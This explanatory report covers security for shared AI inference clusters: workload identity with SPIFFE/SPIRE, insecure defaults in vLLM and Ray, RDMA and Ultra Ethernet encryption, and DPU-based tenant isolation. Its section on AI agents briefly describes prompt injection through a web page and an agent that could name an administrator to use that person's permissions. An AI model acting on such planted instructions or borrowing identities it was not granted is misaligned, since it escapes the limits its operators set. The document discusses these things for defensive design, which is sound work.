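The SPIRE agent first has to prove which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, it presents an identity document that Amazon gave the machine, and the server checks with Amazon that the document is valid. On an operator's own hardware, the proof can be a key in a security chip or a single-use token. The server therefore trusts Amazon, the chip or whoever delivered the token. SPIFFE calls this node attestation, although in most of the methods the hardware doesn't sign a statement about the software it is running.

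The next step is the workload check, which begins when a new decode worker connects to the SPIRE agent on its machine and requests an identity. The worker needs no password, so the operator doesn't have to deliver a secret to every new worker. The agent queries the operating system's kernel to find out which process is calling, then queries the kubelet, the part of Kubernetes on that machine, to find out how Kubernetes started it. If the results match an entry, the worker gets the name. This step trusts information from the kernel and the kubelet, not from the worker itself. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) noted as a weakness that the SPIRE agent did not, at the time, verify the kubelet's identity unless the operator switched that on.

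The worker then receives a private key and a certificate that ties the key to its name. The SPIRE agent generates the key on the machine and sends only a certificate request to the server for signing. By default the certificate lasts one hour, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

Once workers have certificates, they can use mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity. When TLS secures a website, usually only the server does. Each worker sends its certificate, and the other checks the signature against the trust bundle, a list of the trust domain's public keys. Each also signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key and didn't just copy the certificate. The two also agree on keys to encrypt the connection. This depends on the SPIRE server and on an unaltered bundle. An attacker who could add a key to a worker's bundle could impersonate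 anyone to that worker.

The SPIRE agent renews a certificate halfway through its life (SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*), which is after 30 minutes with the default setting. It can push the new certificate to the worker over the worker's open connection. According to *Solving the Bottom Turtle*, SPIFFE's book about the project, the workload check happens when that connection opens, so later renewals seem to rely on the original check.

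### A compromised decode worker

Suppose a decode worker for model A starts at 12:00 and receives a certificate valid until 13:00. The operator has configured the scheduler and the prefill workers to send model A's prompts and caches only to callers named spiffe://factory.example/model-a/decode. At 12:20 an attacker exploits a flaw in the serving engine and can run code inside the worker.

The attacker can't use the certificate to request model B's caches, so the damage is smaller than it would be on an open network. But the attacker can copy the private key to another machine, register that machine with the scheduler as a decode worker, and receive more users' prompts. The certificate contains a name but no fixed address, so this works from any machine that can reach the scheduler, until the copied key stops working at 13:00.

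Short certificate lifetimes limit how long an attacker can use a stolen key, but they don't stop an attacker who keeps control of the worker. At 12:30 the SPIRE agent renews the certificate as usual because the process still has the right container image and service account, and it will keep doing so every half hour until someone notices the intrusion.

At 12:45 the operator discovers the attack and deletes the registration entry. The server reloads its entries every five seconds, and the SPIRE agent contacts the server every five seconds, so renewals should stop within about ten seconds. But the certificate issued at 12:30 remains valid until 13:30. Deleting the entry also stops renewals for every healthy decode worker that uses it, so the operator might prefer to shut down only the compromised worker and ban the SPIRE agent on its machine.

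SPIRE's command reference lists no way to revoke a single certificate. The operator can replace the server's signing key and revoke the old one, but this invalidates every certificate that the old key signed. Teleport, a product that issues the same kind of certificate, can add a single certificate to a revocation list. The list only helps if the receiving programs check it, and Teleport advises customers to find out whether theirs do.

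A quicker remedy is to have the scheduler and prefill workers reject the compromised worker by name, which requires each worker to have its own name. If all the decode workers for model A share a name, a certificate shows that the caller is one of them but not which one.

| What the attacker controls | Identities available | How long, with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| A copied key | One worker's | 30 to 60 minutes |
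| The worker itself | One worker's | Until the operator stops renewals, then up to 60 minutes |
| The SPIRE agent on a machine | All those registered for that machine | Until the operator bans the agent, then up to 60 minutes |
| The SPIRE server | Any in the trust domain | Until the operator rebuilds the server and replaces its keys |

These times apply to new connections. TLS checks a certificate when a connection opens, so an existing connection can outlast the certificate unless one side closes it. RDMA memory keys that machines have already exchanged also keep working until the issuing machine or its network card withdraws them.

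### Who is calling, and what may they do?

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation decides what that caller may do. According to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), SPIFFE "strictly solves authentication", and Vega lists authorisation as an explicit non-goal of the project. The operator therefore has to write and enforce the example's rule about model A's caches separately. Operators commonly put a proxy such as Envoy beside each worker to handle mutual TLS and check each request against a policy before passing it on.

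Even a well-written rule of this kind covers only machines. A decode worker for model A might serve thousands of people, and its certificate doesn't show which of them a request is for. If the rule lets decode workers read all of model A's caches, a compromised worker can read anyone's. To narrow that access, the gateway would have to issue a signed token that names the user and accompanies the request to the cache store. The store would also need to record who owns each cache, and Addagada found that LMCache does not. The attacker would then be limited mostly to the caches of people whose requests had reached the compromised worker.

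Anyone who obtains a copy of a token can present it, whereas using a certificate with mutual TLS also requires its private key. SPIFFE's rules for its own workload tokens reduce this risk by requiring an encrypted channel, a named recipient and an expiry time. In SPIRE, these tokens expire after five minutes by default.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

Suppose a company's search service can read every document, and an intern uses it to request the payroll file, which the intern isn't allowed to read. If the service presents only its own identity, the document store returns the file. Checking certificates doesn't prevent this, because they are all genuine. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and the usual solution is for the service to present the user's authority as well as its own.

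The problem is worse with AI agents, because an attacker may be able to redirect one by putting instructions in a web page it reads. Agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to call each other. According to *AI Identity* (2026), standards groups have mostly responded by treating agents as workloads. The agent gets a SPIFFE identity, and OAuth, the system behind most "sign in with" buttons, handles the rights a user delegates to the agent. The payments company Block runs this combination in production.

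*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes how an AI agent that manages a Kubernetes cluster can identify itself. The agent has its own service account and uses short-lived tokens that only one recipient accepts. When it acts for an engineer, it adds a header with the engineer's name. Kubernetes then applies the engineer's permissions and logs both identities. Whoever runs the cluster has to restrict which people the agent may name, because otherwise the agent could name an administrator and use that person's permissions.

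*aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further and checks every tool call against the person who most recently authorised the session. One of its tests supports such checks. A content classifier, which looks for harmful text, caught only half of the attacks because they were ordinary requests from people who were not authorised to make them.

Workload identity has two serious limitations for AI agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that SPIRE can check only known machines under its control, while AI agents often work across several companies that share no infrastructure. Workload identity also confirms only which program is running, not how it will behave.

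Tracking what a user authorised is still largely unsolved for longer chains of agents. If a user's assistant asks a second AI agent to book a trip, and that agent calls a payment tool, the tool needs a record of what the user originally approved. *AIP* reviewed drafts published in early 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. One draft tied an AI agent's identity to its owner's but did not cover chains of several agents. In another, the authorisation section read "TODO Security". These criticisms come from the designers of a competing protocol, but the missing authorisation section is hard to dispute.

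The IETF's documents on ordinary workloads are further along, though neither of the two drafts here is a finished standard. Its working group published a draft on mutual TLS in May 2026 (IETF, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*), and Sheffer and Rosomakho (2026) revised the draft on credentials, *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, in October. The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage with AI agents. It proposed a project and asked for comments in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

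### What inference software does by default

vLLM, a popular serving engine, enables little of this when installed. All communication between vLLM machines, including KV cache transfers, is "insecure by default", and operators are supposed to put the machines on an isolated network. Part of the reason is PyTorch's library for distributed computing, which sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. The library's developers left out authorisation for speed.

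vLLM can require an API key, but the key protects only some of the addresses on its web server. Without one, a caller who reaches the server can still get answers through an address called /invocations, and on servers that generate text can pause the engine or tell it to update the model's weights. The vLLM project therefore recommends a proxy in front that blocks everything except a short list of permitted addresses. For operators who must encrypt internal traffic, it suggests adding mutual TLS through a separate proxy, since the engine's own channels don't support it.

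Isolation can also fail without the operator noticing. In vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, one method of transferring caches let operators set the private address it should use, but PyTorch still listened on all of the machine's network interfaces (OSV's *CVE-2025-47277*). An operator who followed the instructions could therefore have exposed the service to other networks.

Ray 2.52.0 added an option to require a token from callers, but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates that default 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In August 2026 Anyscale, the company behind Ray, still described the token as opt-in. Ray's documentation now lists version 2.61 as the release that turns the requirement on for every cluster.

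This closes the hole that the ShadowRay attackers used, but it is much weaker than workload identity. Every machine and user in a cluster shares one token, which never expires and is sent in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. The token proves only that a caller belongs to the cluster. To lock out one compromised worker, the operator has to restart the whole cluster with a new token. vLLM makes the problem somewhat worse when it runs on Ray, because it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to every worker, and these often include passwords for cloud storage.

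Some platforms add the missing protections themselves. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, a Kubernetes product for AI, automatically applies network isolation and mutual TLS to every Ray cluster. This seems better than relying on each team to read a security guide.

### Costs and objections

Issuing so many certificates creates only a modest load. NVIDIA's largest Blackwell design has 73,728 GPUs in 18,432 servers. With one certificate per GPU and one per server, each renewed every 30 minutes, SPIRE would sign about 51 certificates per second. By default, it accepts up to 500 signing requests per second from a single network address. Five-minute certificates would raise the load to about 610 per second, which several SPIRE servers could share.

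A mass restart is a bigger problem. SPIRE allows each network address one node check per second. If all 18,432 machines reached the server through a load balancer that replaced their addresses with its own, the checks would take over five hours. SPIRE has a setting that lets the server see the original addresses, but an operator could easily overlook it until a power failure forces all the machines to restart.

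Before a SPIRE agent first contacts the server, it needs a copy of the server's public keys, or an impostor could pose as the server. The operator can install the copy in advance or have the agent download it over HTTPS. On bare metal without a security chip, someone may also have to deliver a join token, which expires after ten minutes by default. Although workers no longer need a first secret, machines still do, and everyone must also trust the system that installs those machines.

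The strongest objection is that whoever controls a SPIRE server, the central issuer, can create any identity in its trust domain without a second server's approval. An attacker with access to the server's database can do almost as much by registering workloads there. SPIFFE advises running the server on hardware that no untrusted workload shares, and Vega recommends several small trust domains over one large one. An operator could give each tenant a separate domain, so that a stolen signing key for one would not work in the others. These measures don't protect a tenant from the operator, because SPIRE relies on the people running it being trustworthy.

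A server failure is less serious than a break-in. Operators can run several servers with a shared database. During an outage, existing workers can continue for at least half an hour because SPIRE agents keep certificates in memory. An operator can set an availability target to survive longer outages, but the minimum target is 24 hours, which requires certificates that last at least 36 hours. A stolen key would then be useful for 24 to 36 hours instead of 30 to 60 minutes. For most clusters, a second server looks like the better option.

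Mutual TLS adds little overhead to ordinary messages. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* puts the opening handshake at 12 to 17 milliseconds and the extra processor load for sending data at under 1%. The book bases this on statements from Google and Facebook engineers about web traffic in 2010 and 2012, so the exact numbers are dated. They still suggest that the overhead is small for messages between schedulers and workers, which can keep their connections open for hours. They are of little use for estimating the overhead of moving a KV cache at 400 gigabits per second, and an RDMA write bypasses the host's TLS software.

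## What protects data sent directly between machines' memories?

*The Computer System Trail* (2026) points out that TLS can't encrypt RDMA writes, because they bypass the operating system. Only the network cards or the switches between them can encrypt the KV cache on its way from a prefill machine to a decode machine, unless the serving program scrambles it first, as KV-Cloak does.

### How an RDMA write works

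The two common kinds of RDMA are InfiniBand, a complete network with its own switches, and RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which carries InfiniBand's packets over Ethernet. Both use the same set-up.

Suppose a decode machine is about to receive a KV cache. Its serving program has the card create a queue pair, which is one end of a connection to another machine. Next, according to *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), the program sets aside some memory and registers it with the card, so that the card can translate the program's addresses into physical ones. Registration produces a local key for the program's own use and a 32-bit remote key for other machines. The program sends the memory address and the remote key to the prefill machine.

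*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes an open RoCE card built on a reconfigurable chip. When a packet arrives, the card strips the outer internet headers and reads the queue pair number and the packet's sequence number. If the sequence number isn't the one it expects, it drops the packet. Otherwise it reads the memory address from the write command and copies the data there. RDMA cards also check the remote key before they allow access, according to *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019). The operating system runs no code during any of this, so it can't refuse the write, log it or find out who sent it.

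### A key that works for whoever holds it

The remote key is a bearer token, like the user tokens in the previous section. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone with a valid key and the matching address can read or write the memory without further authentication.

The holder of a key must still get a packet into a connection that the card recognises. The connection and the memory must also belong to the same protection domain, a group that the receiving program defines during set-up. But if a program puts all its connections into one domain, any client can use a key meant for another. And if a decode machine registers its whole cache memory as a single region, one leaked key gives access to every user's pages. Zhu and colleagues suggest separate protection domains for each tenant, strict limits on which memory a program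 registers, and short-lived keys.

An attacker may not need a leak to reach a memory region. *A Double-Edged Sword* warned that someone who guesses both the region's key and its address gains full access, and that attackers already know from other kinds of memory attack how to guess addresses.

A later attack, Pythia (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019), didn't need the victim's key. The attacker was an ordinary client of a server that also held other clients' data. By timing its own requests, it could tell what the server's card had recently cached, and from that which data another client had read. In ReDMArk (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), an attacker on the network or on one of the connected machines injected packets into other people's connections and accessed memory without permission, partly because several cards generated their keys predictably.

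The main proposed defence, sRDMA (2020), came from much the same group as ReDMArk. It has the network cards authenticate and encrypt every packet, so the cards at both ends must be trusted but nothing between them needs to be. This would stop most packet injection but not Pythia, whose attacker sends only permitted requests.

*NeVerMore* (2022) describes an attack that encryption does not stop. To cut somebody else's RDMA connection, an attacker needs the connection's number and two secret 32-bit keys, one from each end. The Linux component that assigned these keys generated them so predictably that an attacker had to search only 35 unknown bits instead of 64. An ordinary user program could send the forged request to disconnect. The attack worked even with IPsec on, presumably because IPsec encrypts whatever an authorised machine sends, including requests forged by its users.

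The basic checks in RoCE have changed little since then. In 2025, Heer and colleagues still listed its remote keys and sequence numbers as insufficient, and the protocol still has no encryption. Many network cards can now encrypt RDMA traffic in hardware, but *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feature of expensive models that ties the buyer to one vendor.

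In Ultra Ethernet, a newer protocol that competes with RoCE and InfiniBand, each packet carries a job number as well as a memory key, and the receiving card uses the job number to decide whether the sender may use the buffer. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) adds that a trusted component has to assign these numbers. A leaked memory key is then much less useful to another job. This protection may be weaker on bare metal, because the specification counts part of the host's kernel driver among the trusted components, and a bare-metal tenant controls the kernel.

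### Why separate networks are not encrypted networks

Operators already keep tenants' RDMA traffic apart without encryption. On InfiniBand, every packet contains a 16-bit partition key, and a network card drops packets whose key isn't in its table. A central program called the subnet manager fills in the tables. One bit of the key marks a machine as a full or limited member, and limited members can talk to full members but not to each other. This lets many clients use one storage server without being able to reach one another.

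On Ethernet, a common equivalent is VXLAN, which wraps each frame in another packet labelled with a virtual network's number. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* compares Ultra Ethernet's jobs to VXLAN because endpoints can communicate only with others in the same job. Encryption is added separately.

A partition key is a label that tells network equipment where a packet may go. Despite its name, it encrypts nothing, so the packet's contents are readable at every switch on the route. An administrator who copies a switch port's traffic to another machine can also read them, as can someone who taps a cable. The label itself is in plaintext too, so a person who can insert packets into the network can copy a valid one. If the operator puts a port in the wrong partition, a neighbour may receive readable data, which would be only ciphertext if it were encrypted.

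Separation also depends on the software that manages it. According to NVIDIA's manual, its InfiniBand management software drops requests with a forged source address by default, but the manual's example configuration leaves a stricter trust model off.

Encryption doesn't replace separation. A neighbour without the key can still send packets that the victim's card has to receive and reject, and a tenant can exhaust a shared card's resources without reading anyone's data. Partitions keep most unwanted traffic from reaching the card, with almost no loss of speed.

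### Four protocols and where each one decrypts

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames on the link between two directly connected devices. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* explains that each device along the route decrypts the traffic before passing it on, so every switch has to be trustworthy. IPsec encrypts packets between two endpoints or gateways, and the switches in between cannot decrypt them. Operators often use IPsec between clusters or data centres.

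PSP is Google's simplified version of IPsec for encryption on network cards. The Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) is the optional security part of Ultra Ethernet. Its specification (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025) borrows from the other three and from sRDMA. The table assumes 10,000 endpoints that all communicate with each other.

| Protocol | What it encrypts | Where plaintext reappears | Keys on each card |
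|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Frames on one link | Every switch on the route | Those for its own link |
| IPsec | Packets between two endpoints or gateways | The endpoint or gateway | 9,999, or twice that with one per direction |
| PSP | Packets between two cards | The receiving card | 9,999 for sending, 1 for receiving |
| TSS | Packets within a group of cards | The receiving card | 1 per group |

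None of them protects data after the card has decrypted it. The plaintext still travels from the card to the host's or GPU's memory, and the TSS specification leaves protection of that path to other standards. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through these cards, so it needs its own encryption.

*Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that AI data centres need MACsec, IPsec and TSS together. It also promotes Rambus, which sells designs for all three, so the advice isn't impartial. Still, the advice has some merit because TSS leaves the IP addresses and its own header readable, which lets an eavesdropper see which machines communicate and how much they send. The size of a KV cache transfer would reveal the approximate length of the user's prompt. MACsec could hide this from someone who taps a cable, but not from a compromised switch.

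### Fifty million keys, or one

If every pair of endpoints has its own key, the number of keys grows with the square of the number of endpoints. For 10,000 endpoints it is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

Each card holds only 9,999 of those keys, which take up about 320 kilobytes at 32 bytes per key. But Ultra Ethernet's designers want to support millions of endpoints. With one million, each card would need 32 megabytes for the keys alone and would have to find the right key for every packet at full network speed. Each new endpoint would also have to agree on keys with all the others, which could be a bigger burden than the storage in a cluster where workers come and go within minutes.

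PSP reduces key storage only on the receiving card. That card has one primary key and computes each sender's key from it when a packet arrives. The sender doesn't have the primary key, so it still has to obtain and store a key for each connection. IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft for IPsec, proposes a similar method because storing a separate key for every connection strains a card's memory.

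TSS uses one key for a whole group of cards, known in the specification as a secure domain. A management program decides which cards belong to the group and gives each of them the key. The specification doesn't define how a card should prove its identity to this program or how the key should reach the card. The operator has to build both, and a mistake in either would let an outsider into the group.

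### Members of a group must trust each other

With a group key, a card can cryptographically verify that a packet came from some member of the group, but not which member sent it. Any member can decrypt the others' traffic or forge packets that appear to come from them. The specification states that there is no security isolation between processes in the same domain.

The danger of sharing a key is limited because the group's members are cards rather than programs. The group key stays in a protected part of each card, so an attacker who takes over a decode worker shouldn't be able to read it. The worker could still send harmful writes through the card, and the receiver would accept them as authentic if the job number and memory key were right. An attacker who broke into the protected part of one card could decrypt the entire group's traffic. An operator should therefore never put two tenants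 in the same group. Giving each model its own group would limit the damage further.

The group key can also decrypt old traffic, because everything else a card needs to decrypt a packet is in the packet's header or the group's settings. Someone who records traffic for an hour and then steals the key could read all of it, as long as the key hadn't changed in the meantime. In a modern TLS connection, the two sides avoid this by agreeing on temporary keys that they later delete.

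Removing a member is also awkward with a group key, because the management program has to give all the remaining members a new key or move them to a new group. With pairwise keys, the other cards only have to delete the keys they share with the removed card. Changing a group key need not interrupt traffic, because the specification gives each card two key slots. Each card accepts both keys during the change, then disables the old one. If the removed card was compromised, the operator would want the period when both keys work to be short.

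TSS has a client-server mode for cases where members don't trust each other. The server holds the group key and gives each client a different key computed from it. A client can communicate with the server but can't decrypt other clients' traffic. The specification suggests this mode for AI inference on accelerators that serve different tenants' models. Every client must still trust the server. The mode also fits less well when many prefill machines send caches to many decode machines, because no single machine is the natural server.

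### How Ultra Ethernet derives its keys

In its simplest mode, TSS encrypts every packet with the group key itself. In cluster mode, each sender uses a different key, which both ends compute with a key derivation function (KDF):

$$K_{\text{sender}} = \mathrm{KDF}(K_{\text{group}},\ \text{label},\ \text{epoch} \,\|\, \text{rekey} \,\|\, \text{sender})$$

The bars mean that the card joins the values end to end. The label is a fixed text, and the sender is identified by a number or an IP address. The management program controls the epoch, a counter it can raise when members join or leave. The rekey value comes from the sender's packet counter. Nobody can run the function backwards to get the group key from a sender's key, which makes the client-server mode possible. But every member of an ordinary group has the group key and can compute any sender's key, so cluster mode still requires trust.

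TSS uses derived keys to limit how much any one key is used. It encrypts with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also adds a 16-byte tag for detecting changes. Each packet needs a nonce, a number that no sender may use twice with the same key. If two packets share a key and a nonce, an eavesdropper can combine them to learn about their contents and may be able to forge others. TSS builds the nonce from the sender's identifier, the epoch and a 48-bit packet counter. A card that restarts and loses its counter must get a new epoch before it sends anything.

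Even with unique nonces, a key is safe for only a limited number of packets. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit between $2^{27}$ and $2^{34.5}$, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. An 800-gigabit card sending 4-kilobyte packets, about 24 million per second, would reach the lower limit in under six seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes. In cluster mode, the card can derive a fresh key whenever part of the counter changes, without involving the management program. In the specification's example, this happens about every four billion packets, or roughly every three minutes at that speed. That interval is within the range but far above the lower limit, so a cautious operator would choose a shorter one.

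### Stopping old packets from working again

An attacker who can't decrypt a packet can still record it and send it again. The copy would have a valid tag, and if it contained part of a KV cache, it could write old data into memory that now belongs to another user. TSS leaves most of the defence to the layer above, which numbers the packets in each connection and rejects repeated numbers. The numbering eventually starts again, so an encrypted connection has to close and reopen after two billion packets.

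New connections are harder to protect against replayed packets. Ultra Ethernet saves time by putting data in the very first packet, before the two cards have exchanged anything. A receiver that accepted any starting number would also accept a recording of an old first packet. Hoefler and colleagues describe two remedies. The receiver can choose a random starting number and send it to the sender, which adds one round trip. Or each card can store the lowest starting number it will accept. When a connection closes, the receiver raises this minimum above the last number used, so that recorded packets have numbers that are too low, and sends the sender the starting number for the next connection. If the sender's number is out of date, the cards fall back on an extra round trip.

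Two delivery modes still leave gaps in replay protection. One is meant for operations that have the same result if a card performs them twice, and it doesn't check for duplicates. A repeated write is harmless if the network repeats it immediately, but an attacker can do harm by repeating it after the memory has been put to another use. Only Ultra Ethernet's profile for scientific computing includes this mode, and operators can switch it off. The other mode doesn't guarantee delivery, and applications that use it have to detect replays themselves.

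To stop forgery, a card that receives too many packets with invalid tags must drop all traffic for that group and alert the management program. Because the group's number is in plaintext, an attacker who could insert packets into the network could probably trigger this rule on purpose, which may make it easier to cut off a machine.

### What encryption costs

TSS adds 28 to 32 bytes to each packet, which is less than 1% of a 4-kilobyte packet. Speed depends almost entirely on whether the hardware has circuits designed for encryption.

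Bångsbo and colleagues programmed an Intel Tofino switch to encrypt RDMA traffic with AES, so that operators wouldn't need special network cards. The switch had no encryption circuits and had to send each packet through itself ten times for every 16 bytes of data. It reached 0.37 gigabits per second with 16-byte packets and 1.9 with 128-byte packets, compared with 37.2 for an unencrypted RDMA write between the same machines. With 256 bytes per packet, the switch lost 18% of packets even under a very light load.

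Bångsbo and colleagues consider the result viable for production, but 1.9 gigabits per second is too slow for KV caches. At that speed, the 33-gigabyte cache from the earlier example would take over two minutes to move instead of two-thirds of a second. The encryption is also weak. It uses ECB, a mode in which identical blocks of data produce identical ciphertext, and it doesn't detect altered or replayed packets.

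Heer and colleagues got much better results by putting AES on the card. Their design processes 64 bytes at a time, 250 million times a second, for a capacity of 128 gigabits per second on a 100-gigabit network. They describe the encryption as an add-on that runs at the network's full speed. But this design also uses ECB, so it shows that a card can keep up with AES without establishing the overhead of complete protection.

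For faster networks, the available figures come from vendors. Rambus advertises speeds of up to 1.6 terabits per second for its *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Complete Layer (UET-TSS-IP-369)*, a circuit design that chip makers can license. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, MACsec and IPsec can also handle terabit speeds. These speeds are plausible for dedicated circuits.

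### How widely operators use it

TSS is still new. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published version 1.0 of the specification in June 2025 and version 1.0.3 in July 2026. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to the security part, a clarification about how to hide the nonce. BTW Media mentions products and demonstrations from AMD, Broadcom, Nokia and Keysight, but encryption is optional, so a product can support Ultra Ethernet without TSS. None of these sources shows that a large cluster runs TSS in production.

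A cluster that uses InfiniBand or RoCE can't switch on TSS, because TSS is part of a different protocol. Its operator has to rely on whatever encryption the existing cards offer, and serving software such as vLLM doesn't enable any by default. On many clusters, therefore, probably only a partition or virtual network keeps one tenant's KV caches from other tenants.

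## How does a data processing unit keep tenants apart?

A partition or virtual network protects tenants only if none of them can change its settings. A bare-metal tenant can change any setting stored on the host. So can an attacker who breaks into a serving program and gains administrator rights. That attacker can then delete the firewall rules that should have contained the attack.

A DPU avoids this by keeping the rules outside the host. The requirements for such an arrangement have been clear for more than fifty years.

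### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program, which is also a fair description of a hostile tenant. Anderson's answer was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

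1. Users can't tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson rejected the commercial systems of the time partly because of their size. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, with its supporting software, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check in full. Hiring experts to attack a system could not replace a full check, because they might fail to break in either because the system was secure or because they had missed something.

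*SADRA* (2026), an access-control design for clusters whose machines share resources over a network, argues that programmable network cards have two of these properties: they check every remote request, and the host can submit requests but can't change the checks. Both properties come from the card's position between the host and the network. That position doesn't limit how much software has to be correct, so this has to be assessed separately for each design.

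### What is on the card

A BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores and, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, up to 128 gigabytes of memory and a solid-state drive of up to 512 gigabytes. The cores use the Arm design common in phones and run the operator's software. Fixed circuits beside them process packets, encrypt data and apply firewall rules. The host connects to the card over PCIe, the same internal connection it uses for GPUs and drives.

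*Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the previous model, BlueField-3, in more detail. An embedded switch forwards up to 400 gigabits per second, but it can only match packets against rules, count them and measure their rate. A programmable accelerator with 256 threads handles more complicated work, and 16 Arm cores run a full Linux system. Cloud companies use DPUs not only for security but also to take networking work off the host's processors, whose time they can then rent to tenants.

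The operator has to know that the card is running the right software before trusting it with any rules. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains how the card checks this when it starts. The first code to run is in read-only memory. It loads a public key from storage outside the chip, computes the key's hash and compares it with a hash that the manufacturer burned into fuses on the chip. If the two match, the code uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of software. Each piece then checks the next before starting it, and a failed check halts the process or puts the card into a special state.

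An attacker who replaced this software would need a valid signature to get past the checks. But signed software can still contain flaws, and secure boot doesn't stop an attack on a card that is already running.

The BlueField-4 also has its own management controller and a separate 1-gigabit management port. Spectro Cloud's *Build your own bare-metal cloud with NVIDIA DPF Zero Trust* (2025) describes how an operator uses this port on BlueField-3. A control program on separate machines finds the cards over the management network, installs firmware and sends them their settings. The tenant's server has no connection to that network, so the operator can set up the card without running anything on a machine the tenant controls.

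### The default mode trusts the host

By default, a host's administrator keeps some control over an installed DPU. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, which covers BlueField-2 and BlueField-3, describes a DPU mode in which the Arm cores manage all the host's network traffic. This is the default on cards sold as DPUs, but the host's administrator can still update the card's firmware or switch the card to NIC mode with one command on the host, followed by a reset. In NIC mode, a BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive and the card works like an ordinary network card. The command is available unless the operator locks it.

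A bare-metal tenant on such a server could therefore switch off the processor meant to enforce the operator's rules. That would leave only the controls outside the server, such as those in the network switches.

Zero Trust mode closes this route. The operator can prevent the host from installing firmware, taking ownership of the network port, reading hardware counters and using RShim, a direct channel from the host into the card. The host cannot return the card to its default mode. The operator has to do that from the card's own operating system or its management controller. The operator can apply the restrictions individually, so a card in Zero Trust mode may still have some of these functions open to the host.

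The default mode makes sense for a company that runs all its own software. Spectro Cloud explains that the host and the card can work together to give containers a faster network. The mode becomes dangerous when the operator rents the server to an outside customer.

A tenant can check whether Zero Trust is on by querying the card from the host, since the card then marks its mode setting as read-only. But the tenant's own card mostly restricts the tenant. Protection from other tenants depends on their cards, which the tenant cannot query.

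NVIDIA's *NICo* documents an open-source controller that manages bare-metal clusters. NVIDIA's *Overview* gives its first principle as "The machine is untrustworthy." According to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*, the controller blocks the host's access to the server's management controller and locks the firmware settings while a tenant has the machine. It wipes the machine between tenants. It never relies on the host's reports for security decisions, because a compromised host could falsify them.

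### The path of a packet

Suppose a tenant runs several virtual machines on one server, and one of them sends a packet to another server. It sends the packet through a virtual function, a slice of the network card that looks like a separate card to the software.

A tenant's packet reaches the DPU's embedded switch. If it is the first packet of a new flow, the switch has no rule for it and passes it to the Arm cores, where it comes out of a representor, a port inside the DPU that corresponds to exactly one function on the host (NVIDIA's *Kernel Representors Model*). For example, pf0vf1 is the representor for virtual function 1 on port 0. The tenant can write a false sender address into the packet, but can't make it come out of another tenant's representor.

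A virtual switch, a program on the Arm cores, then handles the packet. In the setup NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes, each tenant network has its own routing table on every DPU that serves it. Another tenant's private address normally isn't in that table, so the packet can't get there. Other rules block the management network's addresses. If the packet passes, the DPU wraps it in VXLAN with the tenant's network number and sends it out.

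The virtual switch also writes its decision as a rule in the embedded switch's flow tables. Later packets in the same flow match that rule and skip the Arm cores, so they are handled much faster. NVIDIA calls the route through the Arm cores the slow path and the route that skips them the fast path.

This largely meets the condition that every access goes through the monitor. At startup, the DPU blocks the host's network access until the virtual switch has loaded its default rules, so the machine should not be unprotected while it boots. But on the fast path, the DPU checks each packet against an earlier decision. If the operator later bans a destination, the DPU also has to delete the old rule, or a flow already running could presumably continue.

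The speed of these checks depends on how complicated they are. For BlueField-3's programmable accelerator, Chang and colleagues use a memory bandwidth of 200 gigabits per second when its working data fits into 1.5 megabytes of cache, and 8 gigabits per second when it doesn't. They modelled a program that detects floods of traffic by counting how many different senders contact each destination. With the network full of the smallest packets, the accelerator could examine about a quarter of them, or 1% if its data didn't fit in the cache. The embedded switch could check every packet, but it can't count the different senders for each destination.

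Chang and colleagues took some of these figures from earlier benchmarks and measured the others. The figures suggest that a DPU can apply simple address rules to all traffic, but can practically inspect only a small part of it more thoroughly. The figure of up to 800 gigabits per second for BlueField-4 comes from its maker, NVIDIA, and may not apply to every kind of check.

### The path of a disk request

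A DPU can control storage in a similar way, by presenting itself to the host as a disk. NVIDIA's *DOCA SNAP-4 Service Guide* describes software that makes storage elsewhere on the network look like a local drive, so the host's operating system uses its standard driver.

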